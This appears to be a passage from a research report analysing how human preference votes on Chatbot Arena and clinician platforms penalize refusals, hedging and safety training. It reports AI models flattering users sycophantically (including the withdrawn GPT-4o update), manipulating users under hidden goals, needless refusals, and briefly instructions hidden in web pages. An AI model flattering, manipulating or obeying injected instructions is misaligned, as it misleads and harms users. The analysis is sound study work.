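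Voters may not have become more tolerant of refusals. The program detected a difference in refusal between the two responses in 16% of pairs, but a language model that Movva and colleagues used to look for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. So at least 45% of the pairs behind the estimate contained no explicit refusal, only something milder, such as a reluctant or evasive answer. Including those pairs would shrink the estimated penalty even if voters disliked explicit refusals as much as ever. The newer data show that the penalty still existed in 2025, but they don't show how large it was for explicit refusals.

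Movva and colleagues also read the pairs where the difference was strongest. They report that in these pairs one model correctly declined a toxic request and voters overwhelmingly chose the other model's answer. Some of their examples fit that description, including a request for a sexual story involving an animal. Others are debatable. One prompt asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it, and the other declined because the scene implied harmful acts. Many publishers would print black comedy about cannibalism, and the refusal would be needless under a more permissive policy, so the voters may have been right to prefer the interview.

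To see how much these votes matter, Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the difference was strongest and recalculated the scores. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gained 112 points, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. These shifts are much larger than the ones calculated above, partly because reversing a vote counts the refusal as a win instead of just cancelling the penalty. The data also exclude maths, code and other languages, so the reversed votes probably make up a larger share of the total than they would on Arena's main leaderboard. The exercise shows how much the rankings depend on one's view of refusals, but the 112 points don't estimate what Claude lost by refusing. Adding a term for refusals to the rating model, as Arena already does for length, could provide that estimate.

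The same votes can also train a model to be unsafe. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena data and tested it on questions where it had to pick the safe answer from several. It was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After they reversed the 1,000 votes, it was right 46.2% of the time, and its results on other subjects, including maths, hardly changed. A developer who trains on arena votes to climb the leaderboard may therefore be teaching the model to refuse less, whether or not it becomes more capable.

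People don't always penalize refusals. Movva and colleagues ran the same analysis on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons Anthropic gathered from crowd workers, and found that going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), another analysis of Anthropic's data, found that refusals made little difference to which answer people chose. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several collections and found that Arena's votes, unlike the others, gave models roughly no encouragement to be less harmful or to raise ethical considerations. The size and even the direction of the effect seem to depend on who is judging and for what purpose.

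The effect of a refusal also depends on the opposing model's answer. In the recalculated scores, the newer and stronger models tended to lose the most points, which Movva and colleagues take as a sign that these models refuse less often. If they are right, a refusal today will more often be compared with a normal answer, and Pasch found that ethical refusals won only 4% of such comparisons. Each refusal would then lower a model's win rate more than it did in 2023, even if voters mind refusals no more than they used to.

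## How voters treat cautious answers

A model can be cautious without refusing. If a user asks about a week-long headache, the model might hedge ("this is probably tension"), say explicitly that it isn't sure, ask for missing facts such as the patient's age, or answer and send the user to a doctor, which clinicians call escalation. If safety training makes a model do more of this, any votes it loses as a result will come from prompts it answered, where it is hard to tell whether an answer is worse or just more stiffly worded.

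Arena voters seem to penalize caution. Movva and colleagues found that "cautious, noncommittal framing", such as disclaimers and hypotheticals, lowered an answer's win rate by 21 percentage points among answers of equal length. The noncommittal answer therefore wins about 39.5% of decided votes. The two answers differed in this way in 22% of pairs. Ignoring ties, a model that framed 10 more of every 100 answers this way would lose about 7 arena points. It would have to do so in about 41 more of every 100 to lose 30 points. That is a large share, but a change of tone can affect answers on every topic, whereas refusals come up on only a few.

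The true penalty for caution is probably smaller than estimated. Movva and colleagues estimated the effect of each difference separately, holding only length constant, so some of the noncommittal answers may also have been refusals. They found almost no effect from clarifying questions. Asking questions or giving caveats before answering lowered the win rate by 4 points, but answering immediately without any questions lowered it by 3.

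Other groups of raters have their own preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question did 14 points worse. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested subjects such as abortion, responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering did 10 points worse. Responses that asserted a definite opinion also did 8 points worse, and those that declined to give any opinion on a controversial topic did 14 points worse. PRISM's raters apparently wanted the model to discuss the subject without taking sides.

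### Why the confident answer can win

People often ask a chatbot things they don't know, so many voters can't check the answers. They have to judge by cues in the answers, and confidence is one of the easiest to notice.

Hedging also gives voters some information about accuracy, so a voter who knows nothing else about two answers isn't foolish to pick the more confident one. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of errors by language models, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. If a voter saw one of each and the errors were independent, the unhedged answer would be the right one in 73% of the cases where exactly one was right. In a real comparison both models face the same question, and a hard question makes both more likely to be wrong, so the advantage would be smaller.

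The cue is weak because 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. It also stops working when training changes how readily a model expresses uncertainty. If a developer trains a model to express uncertainty that it used to leave out, voters who rely on confidence will conclude that the model is less capable. Under the fairness test above, this counts as a drop in score with no loss of ability.

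Voters also judge cautious answers before they know whether the caution was useful. A warning that a rash could be an infection most helps the people who turn out to have one, but they find out days after voting. Everyone else reads an extra sentence without benefiting from it.

### Experiments on expressed uncertainty

Studies of how people react when a model admits doubt have mostly measured trust rather than votes. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with phrases like the one in the title, people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. If they had been voting on the engine's answers, their votes might have reflected only their lower confidence in it and not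 their improved accuracy.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes a similar experiment with three levels of wording. According to a summary by UC Irvine (2025), the wording ranged from "I am not sure the answer is A" through "somewhat sure" to "sure", and people became more confident in the answer at each step. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

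A plain label can have a similar effect. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers on medicine, gardening and mathematics. Answers labelled as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those labelled as low confidence 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers had the same two averages, so the label was associated with as large a difference in perceived accuracy as actual correctness was, though both differences were small.

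Signals of doubt don't always change how people judge an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), researchers showed people a model's uncertainty at three levels of detail, or not at all. Average confidence in the model's answers ranged from 3.44 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, and the groups did not differ significantly. People may also fail to notice mild hedges. Participants in *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbots, rated an answer beginning "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration" as confident, as they did answers with no hedge.

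The way advisers express uncertainty also matters. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received forecasts from advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind those who gave a range, a probability, or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. Those answers were just as uncertain, but they included information about the event as well as the adviser's state of mind. If this holds for chatbots, a developer could lose fewer votes by training a model to say "about a 70% chance" instead of "I'm not sure".

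A hedge helps the reader only if it appears on answers that are likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 210 people who watched a recorded puzzle game. A human player described a piece, and an AI player that the human could not see chose one and reported back. With the AI's ordinary messages, participants accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then added an exact description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about wrong moves. Participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

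In another version, the researchers placed the hedges where the model had been uncertain, although its uncertainty only weakly predicted its errors. Participants deferred to those hedges too, but their decisions did not improve. A voter who sees a single answer cannot tell which kind of hedge it contains. Voters may therefore penalize a model that hedges usefully as much as one that hedges at random.

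The penalty may also depend on the voter's language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people hard geography questions, showed them the opening words of a model's answer, and had them choose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French and 79% in Japanese. The 45 Japanese speakers, who each did the task in both languages, were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so a hedge probably conveys less doubt there.

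People respond better to clarifying questions when they can answer them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a pair of earbuds. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences and used the replies to make a recommendation. These participants felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, even when a recommendation broke one of the stated requirements.

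On Arena, a model that asks a clarifying question would often lose the vote before it could use the reply. Most voters judge after a single exchange, when the model has only asked its question and its opponent has already given an answer. The votes also contain few examples of clarifying questions to learn from. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to look for ambiguity, but overwhelmingly answer it directly in normal use.

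Developers who train models on preferences may be making cautious answers rarer. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to wrong answers that expressed doubt. The models' accuracy in picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty.

### When doctors vote

All this might change if voters could judge the answers themselves. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studies votes by clinicians, who often can. The data come from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare two answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. It contains 26,804 comparisons of 13 models by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries.

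MOOVE's clinicians also score answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or below means a clinically significant problem, such as misleading advice. Because the same clinician votes on a pair and scores both answers, the researchers could compare each vote with the voter's own view of which answer was safer. They did this for 5,168 comparisons with complete data, about a fifth of the total.

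Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a "poor proxy" for clinical safety. They emphasize that in 46.0% of votes the clinician had rated the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. But "no higher" includes ties, and clinicians rated the chosen answer as less harmless in only 4.0% of votes. Subtracting gives the full breakdown:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal | Chosen answer scored lower | Higher, as a share of unequal scores |
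|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

When clinicians thought one answer was safer, they voted for it 93% of the time. Ties are to be expected on a five-point scale, since two answers to a routine question can both be harmless, and the voter then has to choose on other grounds. The row on uncertainty is the most encouraging for a developer who wants a suitably cautious model, because clinicians nearly always preferred the answer they thought handled uncertainty better. Arena, by contrast, shows a 21-point penalty for noncommittal answers.

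The safety scores may match the votes this closely partly because clinicians who like an answer overall score it generously on everything. Scores from a second clinician who had not voted would be a better check.

The "poor proxy" claim is better supported when it concerns absolute safety. A doctor's vote for the less dangerous of two dangerous answers counts the same as a vote for the better of two good ones. Clinicians gave the most preferred model, GPT-OSS, a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, and a hospital could not learn that from the model's rank.

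### What explained the votes

Elhassan and colleagues then tried to predict the votes from three groups of features, using each group on its own. They measured success with McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares the fitted model with a coin flip:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model)/(log-likelihood of a coin flip)

It is 0 if the features don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. The last column below converts each value into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the fitted model gave to the answer the clinician chose.

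| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of them | 0.731 | 83% |

The researchers call the second group "surface" features and conclude that these outweigh safety. But the difference between 0.588 and 0.551 is small, and the label is questionable because clinicians themselves rated clarity and completeness. An answer about chest pain that leaves out the warning signs of a heart attack is both incomplete and dangerous. The groups also overlap heavily. Their separate values add up to 1.14, compared with 0.731 for all the features together, so safety also explains much of what the surface features explain. Once the surface features are in the model, everything else adds 0.143.

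In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar site for clinicians and let them give reasons for their votes. They received 1,571 votes and 153 reasons. About a third of the reasons cited depth and detail, and a fifth cited accuracy. The clinicians may have cared at least as much about accuracy, because someone choosing between two accurate answers will give another reason for the choice.

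### Do preferred models do more harm?

Votes could agree with safety ratings on individual pairs of answers and still produce a misleading ranking of models. Elhassan and colleagues report that more popular models tended to have higher rates of harmlessness failures, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between a model's place in the preference ranking (where 1 is first) and its failure rate.

Their own table of results doesn't support this. It lists twelve of the thirteen models. The usual formula for a rank correlation, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models, is

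ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Ranking the twelve models by preference and by failure rate, from lowest to highest, gives Σd² = 267.5, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 267.5)/(12 × 143) ≈ 0.06

which is practically no relationship. The missing model can't account for the difference. Even if it were both the most preferred and the most harmful, the correlation would only fall to −0.16. For accuracy failures, the same calculation on the twelve models gives 0.08.

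The researchers also contrast the preference leader's 18.0% failure rate with 7.2% for a "more conservative" model. The table shows this model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second in preference. DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third, had the lowest failure rate, at 5.0%. The listed models' harmlessness failure rates, none above 18%, are also hard to reconcile with a breakdown by prompt length, which gives 22% for short prompts and 37% for long ones.

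A correlation near zero would still mean that a model's popularity does not predict its safety. But with twelve models, chance could easily produce a correlation weaker than about 0.6 in either direction, so the table is compatible with a moderate positive or negative relationship. The models also took different tests. Five of the twelve had to interpret images of heart tracings (ECGs), a task on which 87% of answers failed for accuracy. All five have accuracy failure rates above 26%, while none of the other seven exceeds 18.4%. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against comparing the models directly. The vote-by-vote analysis avoids it because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Preference and safety agreed well in that analysis.

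### The safety-adjusted ranking

As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues propose a ranking in which safety ratings can override votes. If a clinician prefers answer A but scored B higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the team counts the vote as a win for B, then refits the Bradley–Terry model to the corrected votes. Movva and colleagues also reversed votes on Arena, but they used a program to select which ones, while Elhassan and colleagues use each voter's own scores.

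In the fully rated comparisons, the rule would reverse between 4.0% and 6.1% of votes, depending on how much the harmlessness and accuracy conflicts overlap. The researchers report that the rule noticeably changes the order of the models, moving up several of the more conservative ones. They don't regard the result as a definitive safety ranking, partly because the models faced different tasks.

When one answer is more harmless and the other more accurate, the rule reverses the clinician's vote whichever answer they choose, because the other answer is better on one criterion. A one-point difference on a single criterion is enough to reverse a vote, regardless of everything else about the two answers. A needless refusal could therefore beat a good answer that the clinician preferred, just because the clinician rated the refusal slightly more harmless.

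The adjusted ranking, like the original, gives each model a single number, so a model could rise by becoming either more accurate or more careful.

### A large penalty can explain very little

Refusal and escalation explained almost none of the variation in MOOVE's votes, and Elhassan and colleagues infer that a bias against cautious refusals contributes little to the gap between preference and safety. On Arena, Pasch found that an ethical refusal loses about a third of a vote. Both findings could be true, because if refusals are rare, they can't explain much of the variation in votes, however strongly voters penalize each one.

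Suppose that exactly one of the two answers is a refusal in a share p of comparisons, that the refusal wins a share q of those, and that the feature is no help elsewhere. Its pseudo-R² is then

p(1 − H(q)), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

H measures unpredictability. It equals 1 when q is one half and 0 when refusals always lose, so the pseudo-R² cannot exceed p.

In MOOVE, refusals made up between 1.5% and 5.1% of answers, depending on how the researchers divided the data. If refusals were rarely compared with each other, about 3% to 10% of comparisons would include one. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 14% of decided votes, which makes 1 − H(q) about 0.42. At that rate, refusals would explain between 0.012 and 0.042 of the variation in MOOVE. Even if refusals lost six times out of seven, their effect would look negligible beside the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness.

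But 0.012 is about sixty times the 0.0002 that the researchers found, so rarity is only part of the explanation. If clinicians penalized refusals as heavily as Arena's voters do, refusals would have to appear in about one comparison in 2,000, or two or three of the 5,168, to explain so little. If refusals appeared in 3% of comparisons, they would have to win about 45% of decided votes to produce the researchers' figure, which is a mild penalty. Clinicians may be more forgiving than Arena's voters. The comparisons with complete ratings may also contain fewer refusals than the rest. The researchers' text rules, which look for refusal-like wording, may also have picked up full answers containing phrases no one would object to, such as "I cannot examine the patient".

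To estimate how many votes a model loses through safety training, a developer needs to know the penalty per refusal and the number of extra refusals. The share of variation that refusals explain depends on how often the models already in the pool refuse, so it can be tiny even when a new and much more cautious model would lose many votes. The same problem affects escalation, where a model refers someone to a specialist. Harmlessness failures rose from 22% on short cases to 37% on long ones, but escalation only rose from 1.1% to 1.4%. Because the models hardly ever escalated, even on the cases they handled worst, MOOVE's votes contain little evidence of how doctors would respond to a model that escalated more often.

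## Resistance to manipulation and flattery

Safety training can also change how a model behaves when someone pushes it. People use "resistance to manipulation" for three different behaviours:

- keeping to a rule when the user tries to talk the model out of it
- ignoring hostile instructions that someone has hidden in a document or web page
- declining to flatter users, or to give way to them when they are wrong

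Robustness fine-tuning may aim at any of these. The voter sees something different in each case, so a lost vote means something different too.

### Keeping to a rule

When a user pressures a model to break a rule and the model refuses, that same user votes on the response. Suppose a user argues that the rule against writing phishing emails shouldn't apply, and only one of the two models gives in. If the user votes against the model that refused, that vote looks the same as a vote against any other refusal.

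Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal loses a model about a third of a vote. If the old version of a model gave in on two prompts in every hundred and the new version never does, the new version's rating drops by about 5 points, all because of justified refusals. The drop is larger when safety training teaches the model to refuse more of these prompts.

That estimate may not apply to longer conversations, because Pasch left out those with more than one exchange, where most of the arguing happens. Some users who have argued at length may resent a refusal more, while others may be testing the models and vote for the one that didn't give in. Most people vote after a single exchange, so few Arena votes follow sustained pressure. Refusing on the tenth attempt therefore adds almost nothing to a model's win rate, although the developer may have trained it to do that.

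### Hidden instructions

Someone who asks a model to summarize a web page doesn't want it to obey a hostile instruction hidden in the page, and a voter who noticed this happen would presumably vote for the other model. But ordinary chat comparisons rarely include such attacks, and a successful one might leave no visible trace in the answer. These attacks are most dangerous when a model can send messages or spend money, which it can rarely do in a plain chat window.

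Any side effects of the training do show up in the votes. For instance, a model may treat all instructions in pasted text as suspect and ignore a harmless request in an email that the user wanted it to handle.

In an invented example, one prompt in 10,000 contains an attack, and the new version wins every vote on those prompts. That raises its score by about 0.03 points. If it also mishandles a harmless document once in every 200 prompts and loses those votes, its score drops by about 1.7 points, roughly fifty times the gain. Researchers who fine-tune models against hidden instructions report win rates, often from language-model judges, but a win rate on ordinary prompts barely reflects resistance to attacks, whether people or models do the judging.

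So far this is reasoning from how Arena works. For flattery, there are votes and experiments to examine.

### Early evidence on flattery

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. An arena voter who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it, which would raise the sycophantic model's win rate.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user questioned its answers, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To see whether human preferences might be a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data on 23 features, then used the results to predict which answers people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive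 features. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that corrected the misconception, with an explanation, and one that agreed with it convincingly. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Corrections may do worse on Arena, where the voter is often the person who made the mistake. On the other hand, Arena's voters can look things up, which the crowd workers couldn't do.

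Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Both corrections were accurate, so a model can lose a comparison because of how it corrects someone, as well as for correcting them at all.

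### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off,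 but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The trial was much like a private arena, and the version that OpenAI soon had to withdraw did better in it. If a developer started with that sycophantic version and trained the sycophancy out, the same kind of trial might well show approval falling. With approval as Φ in the formula for the safety tax, that fall would count as a tax, even if the model could still do everything it could do before.

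OpenAI didn't publish the size of the preference, and the users may have liked other parts of the update, which also changed how the model used memory and recent data. User feedback also didn't fail completely. After two days of monitoring that included feedback from the wider public, OpenAI recognized the problem that the short trial had missed.

### Experiments with sycophantic answers

Experiments can test whether the sycophancy itself wins approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a conflict whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either endorsed or criticized that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their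 own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic answer on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Quality of the answer | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, answer labelled human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
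| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A warm or neutral tone didn't significantly change the quality ratings, so friendliness alone doesn't explain the preference. But each participant saw only one kind of answer, and the non-sycophantic answers always expressed disapproval, so the ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues didn't include answers that neither approved nor disapproved because people in their tests often took such answers as approval.

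*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that is close to an arena. In it, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one. The reported test statistic implies that the other two drew about 25% and 20%.

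If those proportions held when people chose between only two of the chatbots, the sycophantic one would win about 69% of comparisons with one rival and 73% with the other. That is a lead of roughly 135 to 170 arena points, but only on requests for personal advice. If such requests made up 5% of an arena's prompts, a model that switched from the sycophantic style to either of the others would drop about 7 points overall.

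The people who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher than a neutral one for emotional support, but about the same for information and practical advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A vote at the end of one conversation can't reflect an effect that builds up over weeks.

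Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came close to running the fairness test described earlier. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four different system prompts, so its underlying ability stayed the same. One version had no special instructions. An "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and two others had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. On a general knowledge exam, all four scored between 53.0% and 54.3%. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, their final accuracy was very different:

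| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The researchers then assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than the version with no special instructions, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. An arena that measured satisfaction would therefore have scored the version that best resisted pressure below an equally able version.

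This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right ones. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed tone and agreement together, so either could have lowered the ratings.

Adding flattery may not increase approval. In the same experiment, neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the one with no special instructions, which already agreed with users a good deal. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated answers about personal and work conflicts, with the answers ranging from critical to extremely flattering. They rated neutral or affirming answers higher than critical ones, but ratings fell once the answers became sycophantic. A developer might therefore gain votes by removing gross flattery, but should expect to lose some by training a model to be openly critical.

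### Manipulative models and Arena scores

If voters like flattery, models that manipulate people might do well on Arena. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the Arena scores of 12 models on 12 May 2026 with its own measure of manipulative behaviour. This measures how much models manipulate users, not how well they resist being manipulated, although flattery counts as a failure in both.

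Each model took part in 1,000 conversations about matters such as purchases and life plans. The researchers gave it a hidden goal and a description of the user's weak points. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 kinds of manipulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of 150, and all four had Arena scores above 1,420. The only other model above 1,420 was GPT-5.4, with 1,468, and its manipulation score was much lower. The other seven models scored below 1,420 on Arena and averaged no more than 30 for manipulation.

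Yue and colleagues describe this pattern in words. Dividing the models into high and low on each measure gives a correlation of

(4 × 7 − 1 × 0)/√(5 × 7 × 4 × 8) ≈ 0.84

where 4 models are high on both measures, 7 are low on both, 1 is high only on Arena and none is high only on manipulation.

That apparently strong figure depends on very few models. With three more like GPT-5.4, it would fall to 0.56. The cutoff of 1,420 also suits the result, because it falls just below 1,424, the lowest Arena score among the four manipulative models. Many of the seven low scorers are old or small, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so newer and larger models may score higher on both measures. Among the five models above the cutoff, the least manipulative had the second-highest Arena score.

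Even a solid correlation would have more than one explanation. Yue and colleagues treat the Arena score as a measure of general capability and suggest that more capable models may be better at manipulation. Voters might also reward a manipulative manner. The comparison can't separate these explanations. The manipulation scores also partly reflect how well a model pursues a goal that the researchers gave it, and Arena's visitors don't give models such goals. The judge's scores were only moderately correlated with human ratings, at 0.459. Still, GPT-5.4 shows that a model can be popular on Arena without scoring high on this test.

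### When voters are right to object

Disagreeing with the user sometimes makes an answer worse. A model may "correct" a user who was right, or lecture someone who asked a simple question. If robustness fine-tuning makes a model do this more often, arena voters are right to mark its answers down.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for both problems in 12,759 Arena votes on prompts in which the user made a claim. A language model judged whether each claim was sound and how far each answer agreed with it. "Wrongly agreed" means the answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and "wrongly pushed back" means it strongly challenged a sound one. The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which the two answers were alike.

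| The answer that... | Won | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed more with the user | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| wrongly agreed | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
| wrongly pushed back | 2.2% | 6.3% | 26% |

Arena's voters slightly favoured answers that wrongly agreed with the user, but their preference against answers that wrongly pushed back was much stronger. Voters who cared only about accuracy would have rejected both kinds of answer every time, while voters who cared only about agreement would always have chosen the first kind and never the second.

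At these rates, a new version's score would fall by roughly 4 points if it stopped wrongly agreeing on ten prompts in every hundred, and by about 17 if it started wrongly pushing back on ten. A developer who sees a large drop after training a model to stand its ground should therefore check whether it now contradicts people who are right, which would be a real fault.

Voters did favor flattery on some prompts, though the averages obscure this. When the user made an unsound claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. But when users with an unsound claim seemed open to disagreement, the less agreeable answer won 3.5 points more often. Preferences also varied by setting. In Community Alignment, a collection of ratings from five countries designed to study differences in values, raters slightly preferred the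 less agreeable answer when the user made an unsound moral claim.

The labels are also uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that their main judge matched human labels on about 92% of test examples, but the judges they tried often disagreed with one another on real preference data. The main judge flagged 42.1% of answers for wrongful agreement, while another flagged only 30.6% of the same answers, so switching judges would remove at least a quarter of the main judge's flags. If some of those answers had agreed with a sound claim, voters were right to like them, and the 55% overstates the reward for flattery. The figures are raw counts, so differences in length or general quality may account for part of them.

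Tone also makes the labels harder to interpret. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote people's answers to sound more receptive without changing the conclusions. The rewritten answers scored higher on standard measures of sycophancy, but a voter who prefers them may just like courtesy. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing without question. People may have been choosing a gentler tone without wanting a less critical answer.

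Separating flattery from fair criticism would require more information about each vote. Someone with access to the evidence would have to check whether the user's claim was right, since voters often can't. Researchers could then write blunt and receptive versions of each disagreement, similar in length, and assign them at random. Adding tone to the rating model, as style control allows, would be an easier substitute, but researchers still wouldn't know from it whether the user was wrong.

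The same pairs should also go to people with no stake in the claim, and back to the original voter once they have seen the evidence. If a correct answer loses only in its blunt version, the problem is tone, which the developer can fix without making the model more agreeable. If the person who made the claim rejects both versions at first, but outsiders prefer the answer and that person does too after seeing the evidence, the first vote rewarded flattery. If informed outsiders also reject the disagreement, the model was probably wrong or needlessly preachy, and the loss was fair.

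## Who votes and what they ask

On Arena, each pair of answers gets one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. Arena therefore can't sample people and requests separately. Suppose group g casts a share s_g of the votes, and a share q_gk of its prompts are of kind k. If safety training lowers the model's win rate with that group on those prompts by d_gk, the overall drop is

Σ_g s_g Σ_k q_gk d_gk

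Safety training changes only the d terms. The other terms depend on who visits the site and what they want, and Arena's score reflects only the total. Votes also can't be used to estimate every d, because a group that never asks about explosives gives no evidence of how it would judge a refusal to discuss them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives another example of the same problem. If men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 knows little about aliens, men will seem to dislike GPT-4.

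### What is known about Arena's voters

By January 2024 Arena had votes from about 90,000 people. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an economist's analysis of 241,768 votes from 2024 and 2025, describes voters as researchers, engineers and early adopters. Both descriptions are informed guesses. The released records contain the conversation, the two models' names, the vote and an anonymous identifier, but not the voter's age, country, job or beliefs. In the 2025 data the identifier covers only one session, so outsiders can't tell how many people were behind the 115,372 sessions.

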